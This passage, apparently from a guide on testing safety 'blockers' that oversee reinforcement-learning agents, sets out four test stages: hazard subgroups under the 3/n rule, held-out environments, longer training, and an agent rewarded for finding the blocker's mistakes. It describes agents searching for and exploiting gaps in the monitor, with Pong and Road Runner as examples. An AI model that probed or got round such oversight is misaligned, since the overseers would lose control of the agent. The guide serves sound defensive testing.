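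2. **Subgroups of hazard.** The team repeats the calculation for each kind of danger, since the blocker in the maze met its overall limit while missing 15 per cent of the hazards caused by the block. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies the 3/n rule to age and gender groups in the same way. If only 100 of the 58,400 hazards are of one kind, catching them all shows only that the miss rate for that kind is below about 3 per cent. If the agent will propose ten such hazards in use, the test needs 584. Deployment should stop if the blocker misses any hazard in a subgroup, or if a subgroup has too few examples.

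3. **Held-out environments.** The blocker guards the agent in places that neither of them has trained in. Each environment counts as one example, however many frames it provides. If a vacuum's blocker works in 20 new houses without a miss, it could still fail in up to 14 per cent of houses. Any catastrophe should stop deployment, as should a large fall in the number of tasks completed compared with the same agent without a blocker.

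4. **A later version of the agent.** The agent trains with the blocker in place for at least as long as it will in use, and the team measures misses at regular intervals. In Road Runner, a test that ended after 10 million frames would have missed the later rise in deaths. The team can also use the records of this training to run a failure search. Deployment should stop if there is a catastrophe or if the miss rate rises from one interval to the next, even if the average for the whole run still looks acceptable.

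5. **An agent rewarded for causing the harm.** The agent earns a reward each time it causes a catastrophe, even while the blocker is in place, which the strip-seeking Pong agent did not. Its training therefore becomes a search for the blocker's mistakes. One way past the blocker that the agent can repeat should stop deployment, however low the average miss rate, because an ordinary agent may find the same gap whenever its own reward favours it. If the agent finds nothing, the team should record how long it trained, since a longer search might still succeed.
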